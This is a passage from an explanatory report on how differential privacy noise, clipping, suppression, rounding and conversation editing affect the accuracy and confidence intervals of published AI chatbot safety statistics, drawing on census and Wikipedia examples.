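Their Bayesian method weights each possible confidential count by how likely the noise was to turn it into the published figure, then works out which true rates could plausibly have produced those counts. This requires a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before seeing the data. They tried a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Their "exact" method simulates the sampling and noise for many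 candidate rates and keeps the rates for which the published figure would not be unusually high or low.

They ran 5,000 simulations for each combination of sample size (100 or 1,000), true rate (10% to 80%) and ε (0.1 to 5). The table gives the range of coverage across the 16 combinations with Laplace noise and 100 records. Ideally, every figure would be 95%.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
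|---|---:|---:|
| Wald | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| Wilson | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 93.2% | 98.1% |
| Exact | 94.9% | 97.6% |

The differences in coverage are modest. A stronger reason to avoid the simple formulas is that their intervals often include impossible values. With a true rate of 10%, 100 records and ε = 0.1, almost 90% of the Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and so did 88% of the Wilson intervals, even though the ordinary Wilson interval never does. The exact intervals in that setting averaged 56 percentage points wide, compared with 44 for the Bayesian method with a uniform prior. With 1,000 records, the Bayesian and exact intervals had practically the same width. Kao and Reiter prefer the Bayesian intervals but also consider the exact ones defensible.

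The simulations are a reasonable guide to a country with about ten flagged conversations, even though none used a true rate below 10%, which is far above most safety figures. For rare events, the result depends mainly on the number of cases and the noise scale, and 10% of 100 records is only ten cases. For the published count of 12, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 2 to 27 for the actual count and from 2 to 31 for the number expected in a typical week.

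### Noise in claims of improvement

Developers often publish ratios, such as OpenAI's estimate that an update had cut undesired replies by 65%. A ratio is more fragile than a count because noise in a small denominator can change it drastically. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, derive intervals for ratios of noisy counts. If X and Y are the noisy counts of events in two independent samples of sizes n_X and n_Y, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is approximately

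V = 1/X − 1/n_X + 1/Y − 1/n_Y + 2b²(1/X² + 1/Y²)

The last term comes from Laplace noise with scale b. The analyst multiplies and divides the ratio by e^(1.96√V) to get the 95% limits.

Suppose a developer finds 100 undesired replies among 10,000 before an update and 35 among 10,000 afterwards, a reduction of 65%. The table shows the interval for that reduction, and for the same reduction in smaller and larger samples, when the noise scale is 5.

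| Undesired replies, before and after | Replies in each sample | Sampling only | Sampling and noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 and 7 | 2,000 | 17% to 85% fall | 238% rise to 96% fall |
| 100 and 35 | 10,000 | 49% to 76% fall | 38% to 80% fall |
| 1,000 and 350 | 100,000 | 60% to 69% fall | 60% to 69% fall |

In the smallest samples, the noise makes it impossible to tell whether the update helped. The formula is also least reliable for these samples. Shoham and Ligett explain that when Laplace noise is not small compared with sampling error, the interval is only an approximation that treats the noise as normally distributed.

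They found the same pattern in published medical data. In a large aspirin trial, with 104 heart attacks in one group and 189 in the other, noise at ε = 0.5 widened the interval for the ratio from 0.264 to 0.298. In a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients, it widened the interval from 0.461 to an average of 141. Most of that average comes from a few extreme draws that push a count close to zero, and a typical width would be nearer 1. The reported widths match noise of scale 2/ε, although the text gives the scale as 1/ε, so the results correspond to stronger privacy than stated. Neither point affects their conclusion that noise is most harmful where the data are already sparse.

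Both counts need protection, and their privacy losses add up for anyone who appears in both samples. A developer with only a few dozen cases may do better to publish one comparison using more of its privacy budget (the total ε it will accept) than to divide the budget among many comparisons.

### An exact total next to noisy counts

The developer of the invented log published its worldwide total of 1,500 exactly, so the privacy guarantee does not cover the release as a whole. If one user with three flagged conversations had been absent, the developer would have published 1,497, and the probability of publishing 1,500 would have been zero. No finite ε can satisfy the definition in that case. The noise in the country counts still limits what those counts reveal.

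Publishing a single exact total usually carries little practical risk. An attacker would need to know about nearly everyone else in the count, or see two totals that differ by one person, as in the deleted-account example. But a reader who sees "protected by differential privacy with ε = 1" above the table will assume it covers every number in the table. The publisher has to state which numbers are covered, for example: "The country counts are differentially private with ε = 1 per user for this week. The worldwide total is exact and not covered by this guarantee."

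Some figures must be published without noise. Gong gives the example of American state populations, which the Constitution requires the Census Bureau to report as counted because they determine seats in Congress. There is seldom such a reason to publish an exact safety statistic. Noise of ±15 would change a total of 1,500 by only 1%, well below its sampling margin of about 5%. Protecting the total with its own ε of 1 would bring the whole release to ε = 2.

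The developer could also add up the noisy country counts instead of releasing a separate noisy total, but the sum would be much less precise because the errors accumulate. With 100 countries, the sum would have a noise margin of about ±139, compared with a sampling margin of ±76.

### Why the developer can publish the noise distribution

Gong argues that developers who use differential privacy can describe the noise without helping attackers remove it. Differential privacy limits how much a change to one record can alter the probability of any result. Those probabilities come only from the random noise draws, with the data held fixed, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the formula, the code and ε. Older methods often lack this property. Slavković and Seeman note that disclosing exactly how an agency swapped records or withheld table cells can leak confidential information.

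Readers need to know the noise distribution because noise can bias an analysis even when it averages zero. Gong illustrates this with a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another. Noise in the explanatory variable shrinks the estimated slope toward zero, multiplying it by V/(V + σ²), where V is the variable's true variance and σ² is the noise variance. In the example, V is 10 and ε is 0.25, which makes σ² 32. A true slope of 4 then shrinks to about 0.95, even in a very large sample. A researcher who related noisy country counts to suicide rates could wrongly conclude that there was almost no connection. A researcher who knows σ² can correct the error.

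Gong also proves, more generally, that an analyst can be sure of correct answers to every question they might ask of the data only if they know the privacy mechanism completely, including its numerical settings. The reader therefore needs to know the type of noise, its scale, and whether ε applies to a person, a conversation or a message, not just that noise was added. The main list in Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes only projects that document their parameters and the unit they protect. Readers also have to be able to understand the documentation. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with users of Wikipedia data.

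### When an interval costs privacy

Computing an interval for a noisy count or share causes no additional privacy loss. The developer or reader uses the published figure and the known noise distribution, without going back to the confidential data. Any calculation on differentially private output keeps the original privacy guarantee.

This stops being true if the developer computes the interval from the confidential count. If a Wilson interval is printed with enough decimal places, readers can solve for the exact number of cases, so the noise added to the headline figure no longer hides it. The clustering calculation for the invented log has a similar problem. If the developer resamples real users to estimate how much the share varies, the interval's width depends on those users' data, and one person with hundreds of flagged conversations could visibly widen it. The developer has to add noise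 to that calculation too, and count it against the same privacy budget.

The usual 95% confidence interval for a median runs between two values in the sorted data, so publishing one for time spent with a chatbot could reveal two users' exact usage times. Drechsler, Globus-Harris and colleagues (2021) note in *Non-parametric Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for the Median* that the uncertainty of a private median typically depends on the data, so measuring it uses more of the privacy budget. They suggest using the whole budget for the interval and taking its midpoint as the estimate. They also found that analysing noise and sampling error together gives considerably narrower intervals than calculating a limit for each and adding them.

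The method used to compute an interval can matter as much as ε. Du and colleagues compared methods for the mean of normally distributed data, using 2,782 records and ε = 0.1. Their best algorithm's interval was 2.43 times as wide as one without privacy protection, while the best earlier method's was 37.1 times as wide. They also warn that putting a private mean and a private standard deviation into the textbook formula can produce intervals that contain the true value too rarely.

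### What AI usage analyses do in practice

OpenAI's Signals dataset uses formal differential privacy. According to OpenAI's guide, version 1.0 uses ε = 2 and adds normally distributed noise instead of Laplace noise. This satisfies a looser standard, which adds a small probability, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition. OpenAI sets δ to one divided by the number of messages sent in the period. The guarantee covers 24 sets of figures on topics, age groups, work use and similar matters, but no safety statistics.

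The guide also gives the formula for the size of the noise. OpenAI bounds the influence of one message at 6.87 across all the tables, then adds less noise because its sample includes a tiny fraction of all messages. If it draws 100,000 messages from about 80 billion a month (the volume that Chatterji and colleagues' weekly total implies), the standard deviation of the noise is roughly 2.5 messages per table cell. That is negligible for a topic with thousands of messages, but for an event that appears ten times in the sample, the noise margin of ±5 would be almost as large as the sampling margin of ±6.

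The privacy guarantee applies to each message separately. OpenAI's methodology page from early 2026 made a stronger claim, that the noise hides the presence or absence of "any single individual (or small group)". An average user sends over 100 messages a month, and the formal protection for all of them together is far too weak to be meaningful. Sampling still protects most users, since only about one in 7,000 average users would have any message in a given month's sample. A safety team that analysed every conversation would not have that protection and would need a guarantee that covers all of a user's messages together.

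Anthropic's Clio, a system for finding patterns in Claude conversations, summarises individual conversations and then groups similar summaries (*Urania*, 2025). It shows analysts only groups above a minimum size and does not add calibrated noise. Its counts therefore have no margin of error from added noise, but there is also no mathematical limit on what they reveal. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, points out that a single conversation can strongly influence how the groups form and can change a group's summary arbitrarily.

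*Urania* introduces the first differentially private method for summarising chatbot conversations. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it counts keywords within each one. A language model then writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) used a baseline of this type to test a newer method, and told the model not to invent examples or claim to have read the records. If the developer publishes the noise distribution, readers can put an interval around a group's noisy size, but not around its description. For example, a group labelled "self-harm" from a few noisy keywords may include news reports, fiction and messages from people in distress, and the interval around its size doesn't show how many conversations are of each kind.

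## Bias from clipping, suppression, rounding and other changes

Laplace noise has a mean of zero, so it does not bias a count on its own. But publishers usually also cap how much each person can contribute before adding the noise, and afterwards they may remove negative values, round the results or leave out small cells. Some also edit the conversations before a classifier labels them. Most of these changes push a figure in one direction, and an interval that allows only for sampling and noise does not account for this bias.

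### Clipping

Clipping caps each person's contribution, and the Laplace mechanism relies on that cap. Suppose one country in the invented log has 12 flagged conversations, 10 of them from a single user. A cap of five conversations per user lowers the country's count from 12 to 7 before the developer adds any noise.

This downward bias falls entirely on the heaviest users, who may include people in a long crisis or attackers running automated tools.

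With ε = 1, the noise margin is ±15, so a range around the published count will usually include 12. If the developer weakens the privacy protection by raising ε to 10, the margin shrinks to ±1.5 but the bias stays the same, so the range will almost never include 12.

The table shows the trade-off between clipping bias and noise at ε = 1, assuming the country's other two flagged conversations come from two different users. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and noise.

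| Cap per user | Count before noise | Typical error for this country | Typical error for the total of 100 such countries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 9.1 | 900 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.2 | 701 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.7 | 505 |
| 10 | 12 | 14.1 | 141 |

A cap of three gives the most accurate count for one country. For 100 countries, with a true total of 1,200, a cap of three produces five times the error of a cap of 10, because the noise partly cancels out across countries but the bias accumulates. The best cap therefore depends on how readers will use the figures. It also depends on how active the heaviest users are. Snoke, Bowen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* that analysts cannot tell where they are on the trade-off between noise and bias without knowing the true range of the data.

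Even light clipping can make confidence intervals miss the true value. Covington, He and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy*, simulated a regression 10,000 times with a true slope of 100. When they clipped the top 0.1% of outcome values, about half of the 95% intervals missed the true slope, and when they clipped the top 1%, all of them did. They call this "silent failure" because the result looks precise, whereas a cap that is too loose produces visibly noisy results. The simulation estimated a strong relationship very precisely, so the intervals were narrow and a small bias could make them miss the true slope. Intervals computed from a log of a million conversations are also narrow, so a small bias can make them miss too.

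For one set of 2020 census tables, the US Census Bureau removed people at random from households above a certain size before adding noise. The bureau says the ranges printed beside the estimates contain "the confidential, truncated value with 90 percent probability". It gives no range for the number of people in all households before any were removed.

A developer should publish the cap and the number of users who exceeded it, so that readers can judge the bias. One person can change that number by at most one, so it needs little noise. The number of conversations removed is harder to protect, because one user could have had thousands, and limiting that user's influence would require another cap. The developer can also avoid the bias by instead reporting the number of users with at least one flagged conversation, which a cap of one gives exactly before noise is added.

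### Correcting for clipping

Evans, King and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy-Protected Data*, developed a correction for clipping bias. It works by clipping the results for groups of people instead of each person's contribution:

1. Divide the people in the data at random into P groups.
2. Calculate the statistic in each group, and clip each result to lie between −Λ and Λ.
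3. Average the clipped results and add normally distributed noise.
4. Also release, with noise, the share of groups whose result was above Λ.
5. Assume that the unclipped group results follow a normal distribution, and solve for its mean.

The last step uses the expected value of the clipped average,

−α₁Λ + (1 − α₁ − α₂)θ_T + α₂Λ

where α₁ and α₂ are the shares of groups clipped at the bottom and top, and θ_T is the mean of the rest. Under a normal distribution, all three follow from the true mean and the spread. The analyst has noisy values for the clipped average and α₂, which are enough to solve for the mean and the spread.

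Suppose the developer of the invented log divides its 400,000 users into 100 groups of 4,000. The groups average 15 flagged conversations each, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. Clipping the group counts at 15 lowers their average to about 13.1, which implies a total of 1,310 instead of 1,500. But the developer can correct the total if it knows that about half of the groups are above the limit and assumes the counts are normally distributed. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the mean must be about 15 and the corrected total about 1,500.

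The correction requires more noise. One user could change a group's clipped count by up to 15, compared with five under the individual cap, and releasing α₂ uses part of the privacy budget.

Evans and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a true regression slope of 3. The bias of the uncorrected estimate grew sharply as they clipped more groups. The corrected estimate stayed close to 3 at every level of clipping, for samples of 10,000 to 1 million records and for every ε they tried. Its estimated standard errors matched its actual variation, and it usually varied less than the uncorrected estimate, which is unusual for a bias correction. With 100,000 records and ε = 1, the method needed more than about 100 groups, because with fewer, the share of groups above the limit was too noisy.

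In an online supplement, Evans, King and colleagues (2022) report that the correction also worked on skewed data. But it failed when they divided 2,047 records on Indian civil servants into 150 groups of about 14 records each and fitted a model with 27 parameters. The true estimate was about zero, and the method produced a clearly negative one.

Rare safety events can cause a similar failure. If a country's 12 flagged conversations are spread over 100 groups, most groups have none, and the counts are far from normally distributed. The correction therefore suits worldwide totals much better than small breakdowns, where a single heavy user can distort the count most.

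Evans and colleagues also recommend publishing the share of records effectively lost to privacy protection. They worry that a company could add so much noise that it releases "a big pile of useless random numbers" and still claim credit for openness. In their two replications of published studies, the losses were 36% and 43%. By the same measure, adding Laplace noise of scale 5 effectively loses about 81% of the records behind a count of 12, but only 14% of those behind a count of 300.

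### Replacing negative counts with zero

When a true count is zero, half of the noisy values are negative. Publishers often replace these with zero because a negative number of incidents looks absurd. The positive values remain and average b, the scale of the noise, so the published value averages b/2. In a table with 200 empty cells and noise of scale 10, this adds about 1,000 nonexistent incidents to the total.

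For a true count of x, the bias is (b/2)·e^(−x/b). At b = 10, this is 5 for a count of 0, 1.8 for a count of 10 and 0.03 for a count of 50. The bias is negligible for large counts, but a breakdown of rare events may consist mostly of small counts.

Replacing negative values with zero reduces the typical error of each empty cell from 14 to 10. For the sum of five empty cells, the adjusted and unadjusted values are equally accurate. For 200 empty cells, the unadjusted sum has a typical error of 200 and the adjusted sum about 1,007. The adjusted sum also varies less from one draw of noise to the next, so an interval based on that variation would run from about 760 to 1,240, even though the true total is zero.

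Readers can correct the total if the noise is Laplace and the developer's only other adjustment was to replace negative values with zero. Noisy counts that fall below zero are b below it on average, whatever the true counts were, so readers can subtract b from the total for each published zero. About 100 of the 200 cells will show zero, and subtracting 10 for each removes the extra 1,000. Readers need to know b, that the noise is Laplace, and that the developer replaced negative values. This correction doesn't work for normally distributed noise, which OpenAI's Signals uses.

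Publishers also adjust noisy tables so that the parts add up to the total. Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto (2020), in *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy*, studied both this adjustment and the removal of negative values. In each case they replaced the noisy table with the closest one that met the requirements. They proved that making the totals agree adds no bias. Because the noise is symmetrical, for every noisy table, one with the opposite errors is equally likely. The errors of the two tables are still equal and opposite after the adjustment, so they cancel out on average. Forbidding negative values breaks this symmetry, so the errors may not cancel.

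They also derived an upper limit for the bias when a table must have matching totals and no negative values:

C′ · e^(−r/b) · Σ (r/b)ⁱ/i!, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

Here r is the smallest true count, n is the number of cells, and C′ is the furthest that any cell in a permitted table can be from its true value. For the 33 counties of New Mexico, with a smallest count of 348 and b = 5, the limit was 0.29 and the observed bias was 0.06, which is negligible for a population table. But if any cell's true count is zero, r is zero and the limit is C′, which is too large to be useful.

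Requiring counts to be nonnegative and to add up to a published total can also move incidents from large cells to small ones. Suppose a table has 20 cells with 200 incidents each and 200 empty cells, and the developer publishes the exact total of 4,000. If the developer adds noise of scale 10 to each cell, the table closest to the noisy counts that meets both requirements puts a total of about 265 incidents in the empty cells and takes about 13 from each large one. A safety team could then see problems where there are none and underestimate them where they are common.

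### The 2020 US census

The 2020 census shows both effects in real data, because the US Census Bureau published its noisy counts both before and after adjusting them. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the bureau added noise to its counts and then adjusted them. The adjustment removed negative values, made smaller areas add up to larger ones and kept some totals exact, including state populations. In 2021 the bureau released only the adjusted redistricting tables. After pressure from researchers, it released the noisy counts behind them in June 2023 (*Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Redistricting Noisy Measurements File (NMF)*, 2023).

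In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) measured the errors with trial runs of the algorithm on 2010 data. They could do this because the bureau's older privacy method had left the total population of each census block unchanged. The average error per block was 4.9 people in the adjusted tables and 39.1 in the noisy counts before adjustment. Half of all populated blocks have 23 people or fewer, so an unadjusted count for a single block is almost useless. For census tracts, which typically have about 4,000 people, the two versions were about equally accurate.

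The adjusted errors are not purely random. When Kenny and colleagues compared two independent runs, the errors had a correlation of 0.45 across blocks and 0.62 across block groups, the next larger unit. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for the voting-age population of towns and cities. Kenny and colleagues square this and conclude that about 40% of the variance is systematic. But if the two runs share a fixed error and differ only in random noise, the systematic share is the correlation itself, about 63%. The average bias in counts of racial groups was close to zero across areas of similar size, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

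The bureau had practical reasons for adjusting the counts. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, a 2022 article on the bureau's reasoning, explains that its existing software needed whole records for people and homes, which ruled out negative and fractional values. Defenders also point out that censuses contain other errors. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* describes the privacy noise as comparable to those errors or smaller, and advises users to combine small areas. The measurements broadly support this for blocks, where missed and wrongly counted people cause an average error of about 5.5. But privacy errors add to the others, and Kenny and colleagues calculate that they increase the variance of block populations by about 75%.

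Critics objected to the bias and to how little users could learn about it. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supports stronger privacy protection but finds that the new system delayed releases, reduced the available detail and lowered the quality of some data. Users had complained of implausible values, signs of bias between rural and urban areas, and poor guidance on interpreting the errors. The report also explains that removing negative values pushed small populations up and some larger ones down.

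The adjusted count is far more accurate for the population of a single block. The unadjusted counts can be better for a sum over many small areas, or for a study of how two quantities vary across them, because their errors are random and have a known distribution. Researchers can also use that distribution to calculate a margin of error for the unadjusted counts directly, whereas the adjusted tables require simulations like those in *An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty* (2025).

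*Best Linear Unbiased Estimate from Privatized Contingency Tables* (2024) presents a compromise that makes noisy tables consistent without adding bias and provides intervals for the results. Some counts remain negative, because no unbiased linear adjustment can rule that out.

### Suppression and rounding

Suppression means leaving small counts out of a table. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, combines it with rounding in a dataset of daily page views by country. For each country and day, the foundation rounds each page's count up to the next 100 and omits pages with 1,000 views or fewer (Triedman et al.).

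Rounding up adds between 0 and 99 views to each published count, or about 50 on average, so the total for 100 published pages is about 5,000 too high. If the last two digits are evenly spread, subtracting 49.5 per page corrects the total to within about ±570. Readers won't know to make this correction if they assume that the foundation rounds to the nearest 100.

Suppression lowers the total, often by a large amount. Suppose a country has 50 pages with 3,000 views each and 2,000 pages with 100 views each. The true total is 350,000, but if the counts for the 100-view pages are suppressed, the published counts add up to 150,000, which leaves out more than half of the views.

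Treating missing counts as zeros can also create false trends. Suppose a page gets 1,010 views a day for five days and 990 a day for the next five, an average of 1,000. The dataset shows 1,100 for each of the first five days and nothing afterwards. A reader who fills the gaps with zeros gets an average of 550 and wrongly sees views drop to zero, while a reader who ignores the missing days gets an average of 1,100. A reader who applies the published rules can conclude only that the average is between about 500 and 1,050, a wide range that contains the true value.

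Suppression causes bias because the missing counts are the small ones. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* makes this objection and adds that suppression affects small groups most. In a safety table, a speaker of a less common language might find no figure for their country and wrongly conclude that the developer found no incidents there.

Readers need the suppression threshold, the number of missing cells and their combined total. If the invented developer publishes its worldwide total of 1,500 and the listed countries add up to 1,290, readers can subtract to find that the missing countries had 210 flagged conversations between them. But if only one country is missing, the subtraction reveals its exact count. To prevent this, statistical agencies suppress additional cells.

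Disclosing the threshold can also help an attacker. Triedman and colleagues describe one who wants to find out which country a person lives in. The attacker uses bots to view an obscure page exactly 1,000 times from every country, then emails the person a link to it. If the person opens the link, the extra view takes the count past the threshold and the page appears in the dataset for their country. A publisher that relies on suppression may therefore have to choose between protecting people and explaining its figures.

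The foundation also publishes a version with differential privacy. It counts at most ten different pages per device per day, adds noise and omits results below 90, so it can include much less popular pages. The cap biases the counts downward. The cut-off applies after the noise is added, so published values just above 90 tend to be too high. For example, a page with 80 views appears only if the noise adds at least 10.

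### Editing conversations before labelling

Before running the classifier, developers may remove personal details from conversations, delete duplicates or replace each conversation with a summary. Any of these steps can remove the words that reveal the event.

Tools that remove personal details often delete other text too. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compared several on primary care notes. A detector from OpenAI deleted 11.46% of the characters that were not personal details, and one from OpenMed deleted 8.25%. A model tailored to Dutch medical text deleted 0.29%.

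De-identification software seems especially prone to removing numbers by mistake. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that over 90% of the items removed from tutoring transcripts as phone numbers, driving licence numbers or course numbers had been misidentified. The software also missed 159 names in the same transcripts. A similar tool could delete the number of pills or the planned date from a message about suicide, details that may distinguish an explicit plan from a general statement of distress.

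Careful removal can do much less damage. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that removing personal details from scanned documents had almost no effect on classifying them. It attributes the worse results in earlier work to removing larger or less precisely targeted areas. This result may not carry over to conversations, because a classifier can often recognise a CV from its layout, whereas the evidence of a safety event may be a single sentence.

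*End-to-end speech recognition modeling from de-identified data* (2022) notes, from earlier research on language tasks, that replacing details with realistic substitutes usually preserves more information than deleting them. Altered details can also cause false alarms, which OpenAI suspected had happened in its own labelling, so this step can bias a statistic upward or downward.

Deleting duplicates can raise or lower the rate, depending on which conversations are repeated. If 300,000 of the million conversations in the invented log are copies of harmless automated requests, deleting them raises the true rate from 0.10% to 0.14%. If 400 of the 1,000 true cases use the same attack prompt and the developer keeps only one of them, the rate falls to 0.06%. The developer can avoid both errors by labelling one copy of each duplicated conversation and counting it as many times as it occurred.

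Summaries mostly cause missed cases, because a summary may omit a brief remark in a long conversation. Suppose summaries preserve the evidence in 85% of true cases, and the classifier flags 80% of those. The overall sensitivity is then 68%. If the developer measured sensitivity on full conversations and corrects with 80%, the estimate for the invented log will be 0.085% instead of 0.10%.

To measure these losses, people should label the original conversations while the classifier is run on the edited versions. The sensitivity and specificity then include errors from both the editing and the classifier, so the usual corrections work. If the human labellers also read the edited text, they miss the same cases as the classifier, and the error doesn't show up in the published rates. Where privacy rules prevent staff from reading the originals, the developer can run the test on conversations that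 users have agreed to share, though those may contain different kinds of personal detail.

### Publishing the unadjusted values

The simplest remedy for changes made after noise is added is to publish the noisy value beside the adjusted one, along with the rules for getting from one to the other. A country's noisy value might be −4, for example, and its adjusted value 0. Publishing both causes no additional privacy loss if the developer calculated the adjusted value from the noisy one. Researchers Erica Groshen and Daniel Goroff proposed a similar solution for the census, according to The Census Project's *How the Census Bureau can help promote accurate research* (2022).

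The usual objection is that such values confuse people. ICPSR's *2020 Census Redistricting Data (P.L. 94-171) Noisy Measurement File, United States* warns that the counts are often negative and often don't add up. Snoke and colleagues argue that most analysts lack the knowledge or computing power to use the file properly.

That objection is serious for the census, where users have to combine many overlapping measurements of millions of small areas. It is much weaker for a safety table with 100 countries, where readers mostly need to add up a column. Negative values can help these readers, since a −4 in one row reminds them that a 4 in another may also be noise. The developer can use the adjusted values in charts and summaries and tell readers to use the unadjusted ones for totals and comparisons.

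The noisy column should include every country, even those with no flagged conversations. If the developer lists only countries that had some, the list reveals information that the noise was meant to hide. Including every entry is easy with 100 countries but impractical with every combination of Wikipedia page and country, so large datasets may still need a cut-off.

Publishing unadjusted values does not correct for changes made before the noise was added. If clipping reduced a count from 12 to 7, the noisy value varies around 7. If a summary removed the evidence of an event, that event was never counted. To assess these changes, readers need to know the cap, the number of users it affected and the classifier's error rates on edited text.

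## Combining the errors into one range

A safety figure usually contains several errors at once, and readers need to know how far off it may be after allowing for all of them. In the invented log, the sampling interval around the flagged share runs from 0.142% to 0.158%, and the label audit puts the true rate in the log between 0.08% and 0.20%. Suppose the log also leaves out 30% of the chatbot's traffic, including minors, business customers and people who opted out, and the developer wants one range for all conversations that week. It can work in four steps:

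1. List every source of error between the target quantity and the published number.
2. Mark each one as measured, bounded or unknown. For a measured error, data give an estimate and a margin. For a bounded one, the developer can defend only a lowest and a highest value. For an unknown one, it can defend neither.
3. Correct every measured bias.
4. Combine the remaining errors, using a method that suits each kind.

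| Source of error | What the developer knows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in drawing the sample | 1,500 flags in a million conversations | Measured |
| False alarms | 180 true cases in 300 audited flags | Measured |
| Missed cases | None in 3,000 audited unflagged conversations | Bounded |
| Excluded traffic | 30% of conversations, rate never measured | Bounded by assumption |
| Noise, clipping and editing | None in the worldwide total | Absent |
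| Disagreement between readers | A second reader agreed on 85% of audited flags | Measured for flags only |
| An unusual week | Data from one week | Unknown for other weeks |
| A definition that misses some cases | No data | Unknown |

The developer can measure an unknown error, assume a bound and say so, or narrow the claim until the error no longer matters. Here the claim covers one week and one stated definition, so the range excludes the errors in the last two rows. Leaving a source of error off the list has the same effect as assuming its error is zero.

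The 0.15% figure needs to be corrected before the errors are combined, because otherwise the range would be built around the wrong number. The human labels used for the correction also need the same sampling weights as the figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* gives the example of a platform that measures prevalence by views. If its labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates from an unweighted test set will give the wrong correction.

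### Which errors add as squares

The variance of a sum of two errors is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero, and their margins combine as

total margin = √(m₁² + m₂²)

This is how sampling and privacy noise combined in the noisy country counts. The rule also holds approximately for percentage margins when two independent estimates are multiplied. The label audit treated the flagged share as exactly 0.15%, although it has a sampling margin of about ±5% of its value. The audited precision of 60% has a margin of about ±9% of its value. The combined margin is about ±10%, so true cases among the flags make up 0.090% of the log, give or take 0.009 percentage points. The audit's range of 0.08% to 0.20% doesn't change at two decimal places.

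The largest margin accounts for most of such a sum. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used a language model to label 17.7 million German tweets. They estimated that 32.7% portrayed opponents as enemies or attacked them with contempt. Resampling the tweets alone would have given a margin of ±0.02 percentage points. Including the model's errors, estimated from 1,000 human-labelled tweets, widened the margin to about ±2.5 points.

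Errors with a common cause are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to both 2024 and 2025, so an error in it would change both estimates by the same proportion and leave the trend between them unchanged. But their simulation drew the two years' estimates independently, as if that error could raise one and lower the other. This makes the trend look less certain than it should. Treating a shared error as independent is more dangerous when an analyst adds the affected figures together, because it makes the total look too certain.

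An uncorrected bias shouldn't go under the square root, because there is no reason to expect it to cancel other errors. If one bias raises a rate by 0.03 points and another raises it by 0.04, the total is 0.07 points, but the square rule gives 0.05. The rule also fails when combining one bias with one random error. Suppose a figure has a sampling margin of ±0.01 points and a bias of up to 0.05 points. The square rule gives ±0.051. If the bias is 0.05, that range contains the true value only about 58% of the time, because it leaves only 0.001 points for sampling error in the same direction as the bias. Adding the two limits gives ±0.06, which contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

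### Simulating the whole pipeline

A real pipeline may include clustered users, a correction, privacy noise and rounding, and no simple formula covers them all. The developer can instead repeat every random step on a computer and see how much the answer varies. One round works like this:

1. Draw users from the log at random, with replacement, and keep each user's conversations together.
2. Rerun the classifier, or change its labels as often as repeated runs disagree. The developer can skip this step if the audit checked the same labels that produced the published count, because the correction then covers that run's mistakes.
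3. Redraw the human-labelled records, separately for flagged and unflagged conversations. Where two readers disagreed, follow the voting rule in the definition.
4. Recalculate the corrected rate.
5. Draw new privacy noise, then apply any rounding or other adjustment.

After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the range.

The third step is easy to get wrong, but *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, the study of police logs, did it correctly. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled the 250 text segments that people had reviewed, recalculated how often each model label needed changing, and relabelled all 3,850 segments accordingly. Its intervals were wide for the rarer vulnerabilities, partly because the human-reviewed sample was small.

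In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues simulated more of the process. They collected posts from six platforms in four countries, mostly by keyword search. A junior fact-checker labelled about 3,000 posts per language, and a senior one checked a fifth of them. The simulation redrew the keywords, the posts and the corrections to the junior labels. The table shows the estimated percentage of false or misleading posts, with 95% intervals, for two of the languages.

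| Errors included | French | Slovak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sampling only | 17.5 (15.9–19.3) | 7.6 (6.5–8.8) |
| Labelling | 19.7 (18.9–20.6) | 8.2 (7.7–8.7) |
| Keywords and sampling | 17.5 (13.9–21.2) | 8.4 (4.5–16.7) |
| All together | 19.8 (16.7–23.1) | 8.9 (5.5–16.3) |

Correcting the labels moved the French estimate above the top of its sampling interval. The choice of keywords made the Slovak interval about five times as wide. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that labelling mostly shifts the estimate and that data collection determines the width of the interval. Their conclusion about data collection is well supported, but their method understates the labelling error because it calculates the junior fact-checkers' error rates once, from about 590 double-checked posts per language, and treats them as exact in every round.

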